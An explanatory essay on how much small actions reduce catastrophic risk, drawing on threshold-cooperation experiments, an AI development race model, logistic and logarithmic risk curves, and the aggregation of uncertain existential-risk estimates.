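In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had players propose a group target and pledge individual contributions before a single round of contributions. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. They divided 400 students into groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each student had €11 to spend on up to twenty poker chips. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15.

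When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player gave far less than promised. When the loss was equally likely to be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. But when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, nine of ten groups bought too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth still had a 93% chance of suffering it. These groups bought an average of 77 chips, about half as many as when the threshold was known. Their players had pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but bought 7.7.

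The incentives explain most of this. After the €0.05 return, an expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95. With a known threshold of 150 and exactly 150 chips on the way, holding one back costs €15. With the wide range, one chip lowers the chance of disaster by a single percentage point, worth €0.15 to the buyer. For the whole group the same chip is worth €2, counting both the lower risk and the €0.05 payments. If everyone had bought all twenty chips, each player would have finished with €10 of the spending money, whereas if nobody had bought any, each would have been €4 below zero. (A separate €20 covered such losses.)

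Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes a favourable case in which countries keep to an agreement because cheating would bring on the catastrophe. This deterrent is weaker when the threshold is uncertain, because cheating will then probably not trigger the catastrophe. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't weaken it if the average loss stays the same.

### How narrow the range has to be

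If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, one more chip within it lowers the chance of disaster by 1/w. An expensive chip therefore pays for itself when 15/w is at least 0.95, or when w is at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction by adding three narrower ranges to two versions of the earlier experiment. There were again ten groups of ten in each:

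| Possible thresholds | Width | Average chips per group | Groups certain to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 117.4 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 112.9 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |

When the range of possible thresholds was 10 chips wide, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had a 30–80% chance of doing so. When it was 20 chips wide, no group had any chance, and the most generous one bought 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold. Doubling the range only halves the chance that one chip is pivotal, from 10% to 5%, but this is enough to make an expensive chip not worth buying.

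Some reductions in uncertainty about a threshold can therefore be worth much more than others. In this game, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half but saved nobody, while narrowing it from 20 to 10 gave most groups a good chance of avoiding the loss. Someone who credited each piece of research with an equal share of the final success would overrate the early work if the research stopped there, and would underrate the last step.

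### Later experiments

Real groups usually have more than one chance to act, and they may learn about a threshold while approaching it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested this with 240 people in groups of six, with ten rounds and $40 per player, as in Milinski's game. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42% for groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240.

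The effect on behaviour was smaller than these figures suggest. Contributions fell only from $119 to $101 per group. A group that paid $119 under the wide range would have had only a 50% chance, so about 40 of the 48 percentage points come from the range itself rather than from people giving less. But in the one-round game with poker chips, contributions roughly halved.

Two other sets of groups began with the wide range and received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 left the chance of success at 38%. One that narrowed it to $108–$132 increased contributions and raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each version, however, the improvement over 42% was not statistically significant. Groups that got the more precise warning contributed an average of $124, which was $8 short of the amount that would have guaranteed success. Only two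 of the ten reached that amount.

*Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* reports a larger follow-up by the same team, Hurlstone, White and Newell, in which 750 people played online in groups of five. Each player started with 40 tokens. All the groups reached a known threshold of 100 tokens, but only 64% reached a known threshold of 150, so knowing the threshold isn't always enough. Contributing a fair share leaves each player with 20 tokens at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher one, while a group that contributes nothing ends up with 4 each. At the higher threshold, players therefore gain less from success and lose more if someone else fails to contribute.

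When the threshold was uncertain by 50 tokens in either direction, 80% of groups reached the easier target of 100 tokens and 28% reached the harder target of 150. The uncertainty had no significant effect on contributions at the easier target. Warning groups halfway through that the expected threshold had risen from 100 to 150 increased their contributions, but at most 36% of them reached 150.

*One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) challenges this result more directly. In a close copy of the poker-chip game, run in Vienna, uncertainty about the threshold had no significant effect on either contributions or success. The expensive chips cost €0.50 instead of €1, which raises the predicted dividing line from a range 15.8 wide to one about 33 wide. This could explain why groups coped with a range of 140 to 160, but not why they coped with 100 to 200. Carlsson and colleagues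 point out that their players mostly kept their pledges, and that Barrett and Dannenberg's players had five practice rounds in which they could see how others behaved. We can't tell from either team's data which difference mattered. The original result is fragile if practice rounds are enough to turn cooperation into collapse.

Carlsson and colleagues did find a strong effect of knowing the threshold in a "weakest-link" version, where every player had to reach it individually. Groups usually succeeded when they knew the threshold and almost always failed when they didn't. Generous players can't make up for one who gives too little, so each player has to worry about whoever might give the least.

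These experiments give good evidence that people can coordinate on a known and affordable target, especially if they can talk first. The evidence that uncertainty makes cooperation collapse is weaker, because the effect ranges from very large to undetectable in fairly similar games.

### From euros to extinction

The stakes in these experiments were tiny compared with an existential catastrophe, but multiplying both the cost and the loss by a million would leave the best choice unchanged. The number of players matters more, because each person in the poker-chip game controlled a tenth of the group's possible contribution, and nobody has that much influence over most global risks.

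Suppose that 8 billion people can each take a precaution costing $1, and that the number needed to prevent a catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of 80 million, or 1% of the population. If the number taken is within that range, one more precaution has a 1 in 80 million chance of preventing the catastrophe. A purely self-interested person would take it only if avoiding the catastrophe were worth at least $80 million to them personally. Someone who counted everyone's losses equally would find it worthwhile even if the catastrophe cost each person only one cent. So when a laboratory group fails to cooperate, contributing may still have had a large expected value, with almost all of it going to other people.

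People may well cooperate less outside the laboratory, because players usually got their money within hours, while much of the harm from an existential catastrophe would fall on people who don't yet exist. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* reports that a team led by Milinski found less cooperation when the reward came weeks later, and less still when it was a benefit to future generations. On the other hand, people may try harder to avoid extinction than to avoid losing €15, and governments can sign treaties instead of making anonymous pledges. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that matching the numbers in such games to real negotiations is extremely difficult. The experiments are useful for learning which conditions help groups cooperate, but we can infer almost nothing about humanity's chances from a 42% success rate in a laboratory.

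### When one act changes what others do

So far, each player has taken everyone else's contributions as given. But a visible act can change them. Suppose that an act adds d to the total and that, once all reactions have settled, other people add r for each unit of d. For a smooth risk curve, the change in risk is then about

P′(x) × (1 + r) × d

If r is 0.5, others' reactions increase the act's effect by 50%. If r is −1, their reactions cancel the effect, and if r is below −1, the net effect is the opposite of the one intended.

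Both kinds of reaction can occur in the same game. In the ten-player example with a known threshold of six, suppose four people have firmly committed to contribute. A fifth commitment makes each remaining player pivotal if nobody else acts, so one of them has a reason to become the sixth. But if six people are about to contribute and a seventh commits first, one of the six can keep their euro. The total then stays at six, and the seventh person's contribution has only saved that player a euro.

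Early contributions can also set a pattern for later ones. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Alessandro Tavoni and others in which the software made three players in each group pay the maximum for the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. Once the players could choose, those who still had most of their money continued to give much less. But when players could announce how much they intended to give, the richer ones promised to make up the difference, the poorer ones trusted them, and far more groups succeeded.

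Negotiators can design a treaty so that each country that joins gives others more reason to join. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that stay out. Each new member makes staying out more costly for the rest, so one country's decision to join can have a larger effect than the cut in its own emissions.

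### A race between careless teams

Some reactions make everyone less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how hostile the teams are to each other.

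If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium is easy to work out. Suppose that all teams have the same safety level and one lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

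s = μ/(en)

If this is above 1, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With μ = 2 and e = 1, it rises with the number of teams like this:

| Teams | Risk of disaster | Equal share per team | Risk added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 3 | 33% | 11 points | 33 points |
| 4 | 50% | 12.5 points | 17 points |
| 5 | 60% | 12 points | 10 points |
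| 10 | 80% | 8 points | 2.2 points |

The proportional-share rule assigns the third team a third of the risk it actually adds, and the tenth team nearly four times the risk it adds. The third team adds so much partly because the first two react by lowering their own safety level to two-thirds, matching the newcomer's, which brings the risk to 33%. If they kept their full precautions, the newcomer would win about half of all races and the risk would be 17%.

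The same reaction can amplify a small improvement. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both choose a safety level of 0.5, creating a 50% risk. If one commits to 0.6 and its rival changes nothing, the risk falls to 46%. But the rival is now ahead and has less reason to compromise on safety. Its best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.56, which lowers the risk to 42% and nearly doubles the benefit. The safer team's chance of winning drops from 50% to 46%.

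This works only if the commitment is binding. A team that can change its mind will do better by lowering its safety again, and both teams will drift back to 0.5. Similarly, a team that drops out of a race makes no difference if another of the same kind takes its place. A company policy that allows weaker precautions whenever competitors have weaker ones makes this reaction explicit and can spread one company's carelessness to the others.

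In the model, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. Suppose each team knows its own capability but not anyone else's, and e = 0.5. With μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72%. With μ = 5, where skill matters much more than cutting corners, the same change lowers it from 3% to 1.3%. Only the less capable teams take risks when μ = 5, and a less capable team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

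Information can also be harmful. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the risk is 50% if neither team knows either team's capability and 67% if both know both, because a team that sees a close rival has more to lose by being cautious and a strong reason to hurry. Knowing the threshold helped the poker-chip players, by contrast, because it gave them more to lose by cheating.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that the teams are equally hostile, choose their safety levels once, and know exactly how much danger each shortcut creates. Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate μ or e for any real industry, so the percentages only illustrate how the model works. For valuing a small act, the model is more useful for showing that the sign and size of r depend on the situation, and that assuming r = 0 is a substantive claim about how rivals will behave.

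## Curved responses: why the starting level of risk matters

The same safety work can remove a lot of risk in one situation and almost none in another, even if there is no threshold nearby and nobody reacts to the work. Effort often changes risk most when a bad outcome is neither very likely nor very unlikely.

### The logistic curve

The usual model of this is the logistic curve. The odds of a catastrophe are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. The log-odds, z, are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

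z = ln[p/(1 − p)], or equivalently p = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, a risk of 1% has −4.6, and a risk of 99% has +4.6. Adam Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, points out that this scale stretches probabilities near 0 and 1. Going from 1% to 0.01% takes 4.6 units of log-odds, compared with 2.2 for going from 75% to 25%.

Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) uses this curve for the chance that a surviving civilisation achieves a very good future. The model assumes that one unit of effort moves the log-odds by a fixed amount, α, wherever they start. The same assumption can be made about risk. The slope of the curve is

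dp/dz = e^(−z)/(1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

so a unit of effort changes the risk by about α × p(1 − p). If α is 0.01, the results are:

| Starting risk | Reduction (percentage points) | Reduction as a share of the starting risk | Expected lives saved, of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.8 million |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.1% | 7.2 million |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.5% | 20 million |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.9% | 7.2 million |
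| 1% | 0.01 | 0.99% | 0.8 million |

The same push reduces risk 25 times as much when the starting risk is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. At low starting risks, it removes a nearly constant fraction of the risk, about 1% in this example, so the absolute reduction shrinks as the starting risk does.

A threshold can also produce the logistic curve. If people's uncertainty about the gap to the threshold has a logistic distribution, then widening the gap by a fixed amount lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, however far away they expect the threshold to be. A logistic distribution is bell-shaped, with slightly heavier tails than a normal distribution.

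The calculation depends on α as well as the starting risk, and α can differ enormously between problems. If work on a 1% risk moves the log-odds ten times as far as work on a 10% risk, it removes slightly more risk (0.099 percentage points against 0.09). Forethought also warns that α can change within a single problem as more effort goes in. Finally, the formula applies to the risk in one particular situation, whereas a 50% estimate may be an average over possible worlds in which the outcome is nearly settled.

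### Counting progress in log-odds

*Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* is a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. In it, an investor hopes a security expert can raise a badly run drone company's chance of building a secure system from 0% to 10%. The expert answers that a few tactful tips might improve the odds against success from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, which still rounds to a 0.0% chance. If the chance were already 15%, the expert would think it sensible to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

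Both projects could receive the same increase in log-odds. Multiplying the odds of success by five raises a 15% chance to 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large as the drone company's. But even the smaller gain can matter if the stakes are high enough. Raising the chance of human survival by four in a million is worth four microdooms, or 32,000 expected lives among people now alive.

Yudkowsky later applied the same idea to humanity in a post known as "Death with Dignity". He argued that survival looks so unlikely that doubling its chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%", and proposed measuring progress in log-odds instead. Each doubling of the odds of survival then counts as one bit of progress, however low the odds were. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the goal of maximising log-odds but finds the talk of dying demotivating. He prefers "play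 to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic, which means that a player who is losing badly should work out which cards could still win the game and prepare for drawing one of them.

With log-odds, people who disagree about the overall risk can agree about progress. Suppose an optimist puts the risk at 10% and a pessimist puts it at 99%, and both think that a discovery halves the odds of catastrophe. The optimist's estimate falls by 4.7 percentage points and the pessimist's by only about one, but in log-odds both fall by one bit.

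Log-odds also give a sensible way to divide credit when success depends on many separate projects. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds, raising the chance to just over 50%. Counted in order, the first project adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 17, but leaving out any one of them would lower the final chance to 34%. Someone who confidently expects the other nine to succeed should therefore value the remaining one at 17 points, even if it comes first. This reasoning doesn't apply if the 0.1% estimate already accounts for everything other people will do.

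Maximising expected log-odds can lead to bad choices, though. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. One project would certainly double the odds, raising the chance to 2%. Another has a 10% chance of raising it to 50%, and otherwise changes nothing. The first project gains more log-odds on average (0.69 against 0.46), but the second gives humanity a 5.9% chance of survival, about three times as high. There may still be a practical reason to favour steady progress, because people who badly want a solution tend to overestimate long shots. Ladish suspects this worry is the main reason for Yudkowsky's bleak wording.

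A more serious objection is that someone who thinks the outcome is overdetermined should expect almost no effect from their own work. Suppose a researcher believes humanity's chance of survival is 1 in 10²⁰. Doubling it saves less than a ten-billionth of a life among the people now alive. Even with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake, it saves only a millionth of a life. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $100 donation for bednets would save 25,000 times as many. The doubling is still a full bit of progress. The same problem arises for someone who is just as sure that humanity will survive.

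This objection is right, but it only applies to people with extreme confidence. At a 0.1% chance of survival, one more bit is worth about 8 million expected lives. According to the forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Yudkowsky has since said that "Death with Dignity" was about changes in log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number. Changes in log-odds are enough to measure progress on one problem, but someone choosing between that problem and bednets also needs the absolute number.

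### Small shifts and rare extremes

On the logistic curve, a given push changes every small risk by about the same proportion. Other curves behave differently in their tails, the regions far from the average. For example, UCAR's *What Does it Mean to Change the Mean?* explains that a slight rise in average temperature can greatly increase the number of days with record heat, because the whole distribution moves towards the hot end.

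Suppose a disaster happens when some quantity rises far enough above its average. The next table shows the effect of moving the average 0.1 standard deviations closer to the danger level. The last column is for a power-law tail, in which the chance of exceeding a level x is proportional to 1/x³.

| Danger level (standard deviations above the old average) | Normal: chance before | Normal: chance after | Normal: relative increase | Power law: relative increase |
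|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 18.4% | 16% | 37% |
| 2 | 2.28% | 2.87% | 26% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.187% | 38% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0048% | 52% | 8% |

With a normal distribution, the same sideways shift of the curve raises the probability of a rarer disaster by a larger proportion, because the curve falls proportionally faster further into its tail. A power-law tail falls proportionally more slowly further out, so the same shift makes a smaller relative difference there.

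Expected value depends on the absolute change in probability. The move adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of passing the nearest level, a 16% increase. It adds only 0.0016 points at the furthest level, about 1,500 times less, even though that is a 52% increase.

If the power law starts with a 13% chance of passing one standard deviation, its chance of passing four is 0.2%, over sixty times the chance under a normal distribution. An 8% increase in that chance adds 0.016 percentage points, about ten times as much as the 52% increase adds under the normal distribution. Someone who wrongly assumed a normal distribution would therefore overestimate the relative increase in risk and underestimate the absolute increase.

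Reducing variability can cut risk more than improving the average. If outcomes are normally distributed and the danger level is four standard deviations from the average, moving the average 0.1 standard deviations further from danger cuts the risk by 35%. Shrinking the standard deviation by a tenth, with the average unchanged, cuts it by 86%. A safety programme that prevents unusually bad days could therefore be worth more than one that makes a typical day slightly better, even if the second improves the average more.

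These results depend on the shape of the tail, which varies in real data. Loikith and Neelin (2014) report that daily temperatures in some places have shorter tails than a normal distribution. In those places, a simple shift towards warmth changes the frequency of extremes more than it does where tails are normal or long. Since no one shape fits daily temperatures everywhere, using a normal curve for something as poorly understood as an existential catastrophe is at best a guess.

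### Diminishing returns

Another common curve is logarithmic, with each doubling of effort achieving about the same amount. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from a problem that is solved once total spending reaches some amount D. Spending less achieves nothing. If D is unknown but equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between $1 million and $1 trillion, going from $1 million to $2 million adds five percentage points to the chance of success, and so does going from $100 billion to $200 billion. The next dollar therefore adds 100,000 times less to the chance of success at $100 billion than at $1 million.

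The proportional-share rule was exact when the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. Here the uncertainty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

A research field with many separate problems can show the same pattern. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable to solve, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort solves about as many problems as the last. The pattern partly holds even if they don't know how hard each problem is and work on all of them at once. In one simulation with 100 problems, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units made further work 1.4 times less productive,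 compared with the factor of 2 that a logarithmic curve implies. With 200 problems and a wider range of difficulties, the factor was 1.9.

Some evidence for logarithmic returns comes from outside the models. Cotton-Barratt notes that new drug approvals in the United States have accumulated at a roughly steady rate while spending has grown exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. He admits that other factors may partly explain why approvals haven't kept pace with spending. The logarithmic approximation tends to fail at the beginning and end of a field. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who measured progress by counting leading contributors and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones.

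The logarithmic model in the 2023 microdoom post reaches its 20-point reduction with 100,000 people working on AI safety. For a workforce of n, the curve is

R(n) = 0.20 × ln(n)/ln(100,000)

The slope is 0.20/(n × ln 100,000), where n is the number of people in the field. With 350 people, that is about 0.00005, or 49.6 microdooms, which explains the post's figure of 49 for one more career. Dividing the 20 percentage points evenly among 100,000 people gives 2 microdooms each. This even split understates the effect of each recruit until the field has about 8,700 people, and overstates it after that. When the field reaches 100,000, one more person averts 0.17 microdooms.

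The result depends much more on the current workforce than on the ideal one. If 700 people already worked in the field, the next person would avert 25 microdooms instead of 49. Raising the ideal workforce tenfold, to a million, lowers the figure only to 41.

It also depends on the type of curve. The forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the cost-effectiveness of opportunities follows a power law and people take the best ones first, the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/xʰ, where x is the total spent so far. A logarithmic curve has h = 1. The post reports that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has used h = 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell, which means that doubling the spending lowers the value of the next dollar by only 23%. All four curves below reach 20 points with 100,000 people:

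| Curve | Reduction from the first 350 people (points) | Microdooms averted by one more |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.07 | 2 |
| h = 0.375 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Square root | 1.2 | 17 |
| Logarithmic | 10.2 | 49 |

Anyone who uses the figure of 49 also accepts that 350 people had already cut existential risk by about ten percentage points. Someone who doubts that could reasonably use a different curve. If AI safety was still a new field in 2023, Wagner-Döbler's results favour the square root, which would make the next career worth about a third as much.

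The workers' contributions vary widely around the post's other figure, an average of 286 microdooms for each of the 350 existing workers. The post assumes that contributions follow a Pareto distribution, with 10% of workers responsible for 90% of the total. Under that assumption, the median worker averts 31 microdooms, a worker at the 10th percentile averts 14, and one at the 90th averts 269. The average is higher than even the 90th percentile because a few people contribute so much. A typical recruit who expected to achieve the average would overestimate their effect about ninefold. If new recruits varied as much as existing workers, the median recruit would avert about 5 microdooms, compared with the logarithmic model's average of 49.

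The post calls these models extremely naive. They are useful for showing how to get from assumptions to an answer, since each step is easy to check and change. None of their main inputs comes from a measurement of how much AI safety work has reduced risk.

### Choosing the curve

Logistic and logarithmic curves can lead to opposite conclusions about a neglected problem that looks nearly hopeless. On a logistic curve with a constant α, each unit of work raises the chance of success by more than the last until that chance reaches 50%, whereas on a logarithmic curve the first units are the most valuable. Details of the problem can help us choose between the curves. For example, nobody could develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people for $1 million, so doubling that budget would achieve almost nothing by itself.

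S-shaped curves that look alike in the middle can differ enormously at the ends. This table shows how many times more a small push changes the risk when it starts at 50% than when it starts lower. It compares three curves, each from a different distribution for the uncertainty about a threshold. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped with power-law tails.

| Starting risk | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
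|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 25 | 15 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 2,500 | 1,000 | 10 million |

If a push lowers a 50% risk by one percentage point, the same push lowers a 0.01% risk by about one chance in 100,000 on the normal curve and about one chance in a billion on the Cauchy curve. Experience with risks near 50% would do little to show which figure is right.

A risk may not follow an S-shaped curve. Howes discusses a model in which a disaster must start, then grow to a global scale, and then kill everyone who is left. The risk of extinction is the product of the probabilities of the three stages, so halving any one of them halves the total. If each stage has a 10% chance, halving one lowers the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, and the log-odds fall by 0.69. If each has a 90% chance, halving one lowers the risk from 73% to 36%. On a logistic curve, reducing the log-odds by 0.69 would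 lower that 73% risk only to 57%. In this model, an equally effective safeguard removes the most risk when the risk is highest, rather than when it is near 50%, as on a logistic curve.

Howes wanted a scale on which equal steps towards safety would deserve equal resources, but he didn't find a good reason to think that log-odds are such a scale. He concludes that people use them mostly because they are mathematically convenient, and cites the sociologist Paul Allison's warning that this doesn't make them more realistic. Relying on the 25-fold difference between a push at 50% and the same push at 1% therefore requires evidence about how the particular danger responds to effort. For a pandemic, researchers might be able to estimate the effect of faster detection on the chance that an outbreak spreads worldwide, even though they can't observe the full curve from the first infection to extinction.

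## What one overall risk figure conceals

A 20% risk of catastrophe can mean that the outcome is still unsettled and has a one-in-five chance of going badly. It can also mean that humanity is either almost certainly doomed or almost certainly safe, depending on facts nobody knows yet, with a one-in-five chance that those facts are bad. The expected loss is the same in both cases, but on the logistic curve, a small safety project reduces the risk about forty times as much in the first.

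### The same average from different worlds

Call each way the unknown facts could turn out a possible world. Suppose the risk is 99% in a fifth of these worlds and 0.25% in the rest. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 0.25% = 20%. As before, a small action on the logistic curve lowers a risk of p by about α × p(1 − p). With α = 0.01, the results are:

| | Share of worlds | Risk there | Reduction there (points) | Contribution to the total (points) |
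|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every world alike | 100% | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mixture: doomed worlds | 20% | 99% | 0.0099 | 0.002 |
| Mixture: safe worlds | 80% | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.002 |

The action saves about 13 million expected lives (of 8 billion) if every world is alike, and about 320,000 in the mixture.

To see where the difference comes from, write P for the overall risk, which is the average of p across worlds. The average effect depends on E[p(1 − p)], where E means the average, and this equals E[p] − E[p²]. The variance of p, which measures how far the worlds differ, is Var(p) = E[p²] − P². Putting these together gives

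E[p(1 − p)] = P(1 − P) − Var(p)

Putting the overall figure P straight into the logistic formula gives only the first term, P(1 − P), and omits the variance that should be subtracted from it. In the mixture, P(1 − P) is 0.16 and the variance is 0.156, so the correct value is 0.004. Because a variance is never negative, the shortcut can overstate the effect but never understate it. In the extreme case, a mixture of worlds with risks of exactly 0% and 100%, the variance equals P(1 − P) and the action has no effect.

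Smaller differences in risk between worlds cause little error. If the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the variance is 0.01, and the shortcut overstates the effect by about 7%.

The correction also depends on the logistic curve. If an action instead removes 1% of whatever risk there is, its effect is proportional to p, so it lowers a 20% risk by 0.2 percentage points in both situations. α may also vary between worlds. If the doomed worlds are doomed because nobody has tried the obvious precautions, a small project might move the log-odds much further in those worlds.

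### Planning for the tightrope

Garfinkel's talk *Catastrophic Risks From Unsafe AI* sorts the possibilities into three kinds of scenario. In a "bumper" scenario humanity will be fine whatever it does, in a "waterfall" scenario it is doomed whatever it does, and in a "tightrope" scenario the outcome depends on what people do. He advises people who work on these risks to mostly assume they are in a tightrope scenario.

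The variance formula supports this advice. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a bumper world with a risk of 0.1%, a 20% chance of a tightrope world with a risk of 50%, and a 10% chance of a waterfall world with a risk of 99.9%. The overall risk is again about 20%. On the logistic curve, the tightrope world accounts for 98% of the effect of a small action, although its probability is only 20%. Someone choosing between two safety projects can nearly ignore the other worlds, provided both projects cost the same in all of them.

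Someone comparing a safety project with bednets has to consider the other worlds too. The project makes much difference only in the tightrope worlds, so assuming that we live in one overstates its benefit about fivefold. An action's downsides can also differ between worlds. Delaying a useful technology might be worthwhile in a tightrope world but purely harmful in the 70% of worlds where it was safe all along.

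Conditioning on the tightrope also makes wishful thinking easier. A researcher has to decide which worlds count as open, and the most attractive ones are those where the researcher's own plan would work. Suppose a plan is useless unless three independent assumptions are all true, each with a 20% chance. If all three hold, the plan is eight times as effective as an ordinary one. The probability of that is only 0.8%, so the plan's expected effect is 6.4% of the ordinary plan's. A researcher who treats the assumptions as given overrates the plan by a factor of 125.

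This doesn't refute Garfinkel's advice, since the outcome may be open for reasons unrelated to anyone's favourite plan. Garfinkel says it is unclear how strong the protections against dangerous AI would have to be, so nobody can identify the tightrope worlds with much confidence. The safeguard is to write down the probability of every assumption and multiply by it at the end.

### Three meanings of "1% of the total risk"

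If the overall risk is 20%, someone who says that a cause accounts for 1% of it might mean that 1% of the scenarios ending in catastrophe begin with that cause. They might mean that it supplies 1% of some input, such as dangerous experiments. Or they might mean that the risk would fall to 19.8% if the cause disappeared. Only the last of these is an estimate of how much removing the cause would reduce the risk.

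Suppose a hundred laboratories do equal numbers of experiments with a deadly pathogen. One is careless and has a 5% chance of letting it escape, while the others have a 0.1% chance each. The careless laboratory does 1% of the experiments but accounts for 34% of the expected escapes. If the government closes it and its work stops, most of that 34% disappears. But if an equally careless laboratory takes over the work, the closure doesn't reduce the risk. The laboratory's share of the experiments, its share of the expected escapes and the share of the risk removed by closing it are all close to 1% only if the laboratories are equally careful, escapes are rare, and nobody takes over the work.

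In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at about 1 in 10, so AI accounted for about 60% of the total risk. Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI estimate alone were off by that much, AI's share could be anywhere from a third to about four-fifths.

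The share also depends on how the forecaster sorts the scenarios. A forum post, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It might include only systems that pursue their own goals, or it might also include obedient systems used by a malicious person and systems without goals that destabilise nuclear deterrence. A forecaster could count a nuclear war caused by such destabilisation under either AI or nuclear war, to which Ord gave about 1 in 1,000. Moving it from one category to the other changes both shares without reducing the risk.

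Removing AI would lower Ord's total by ten points if every world that escaped an AI catastrophe also escaped the others, and if AI had no effect on the other risks. But some of those worlds would probably suffer a different catastrophe later in the century, which would make the reduction smaller. The reduction would be larger if AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, and smaller if AI helps prevent them. Newer surveys don't measure this reduction either. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published in 2026, asks for the chance that a catastrophe from any source kills over 10% of people, and for the chance of one that AI directly causes. Dividing the second answer by the first gives the share of catastrophe scenarios that AI directly causes, which is a poor guide to how much safer the world would be without AI.

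### Multiplying uncertain steps

Some forecasters break the route to catastrophe into steps and multiply the probabilities of those steps. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest, Bates argues that they pay too little attention to how uncertain each step is. Bates asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for a probability at each step of a six-step model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The model runs from strong incentives to build very capable AI systems to a permanent loss of human control. Multiplying the typical answers gave a risk of 18.7%.

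Bates then simulated 5,000 possible worlds. For each world, a computer picked a respondent at random for each of the six steps and multiplied their six answers. The median risk was below 3%, but a few very dangerous worlds raised the arithmetic mean to 9.65%. In about 5% of the worlds, the risk was at least 50%.

The mean and median differ so much because low answers affect a product more than high ones. Six steps of 60% each multiply to 4.7%. Lowering one step to 10% cuts the product to 0.8%, but raising one to 100% only increases it to 7.8%.

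Bates's headline figure is lower still, at 1.6%. It is the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by averaging the log-odds of all the simulated worlds and converting the result back into a probability. But if the simulated worlds are all equally likely to be the real one, the overall risk is the arithmetic mean of their risks, 9.65%. Likewise, if a coin is equally likely to have a 0.2% or a 40% chance of landing heads, the overall chance of heads is 20.1%. Anyone who multiplies the risk by what is at stake should therefore use 9.65%, about six times the headline figure.

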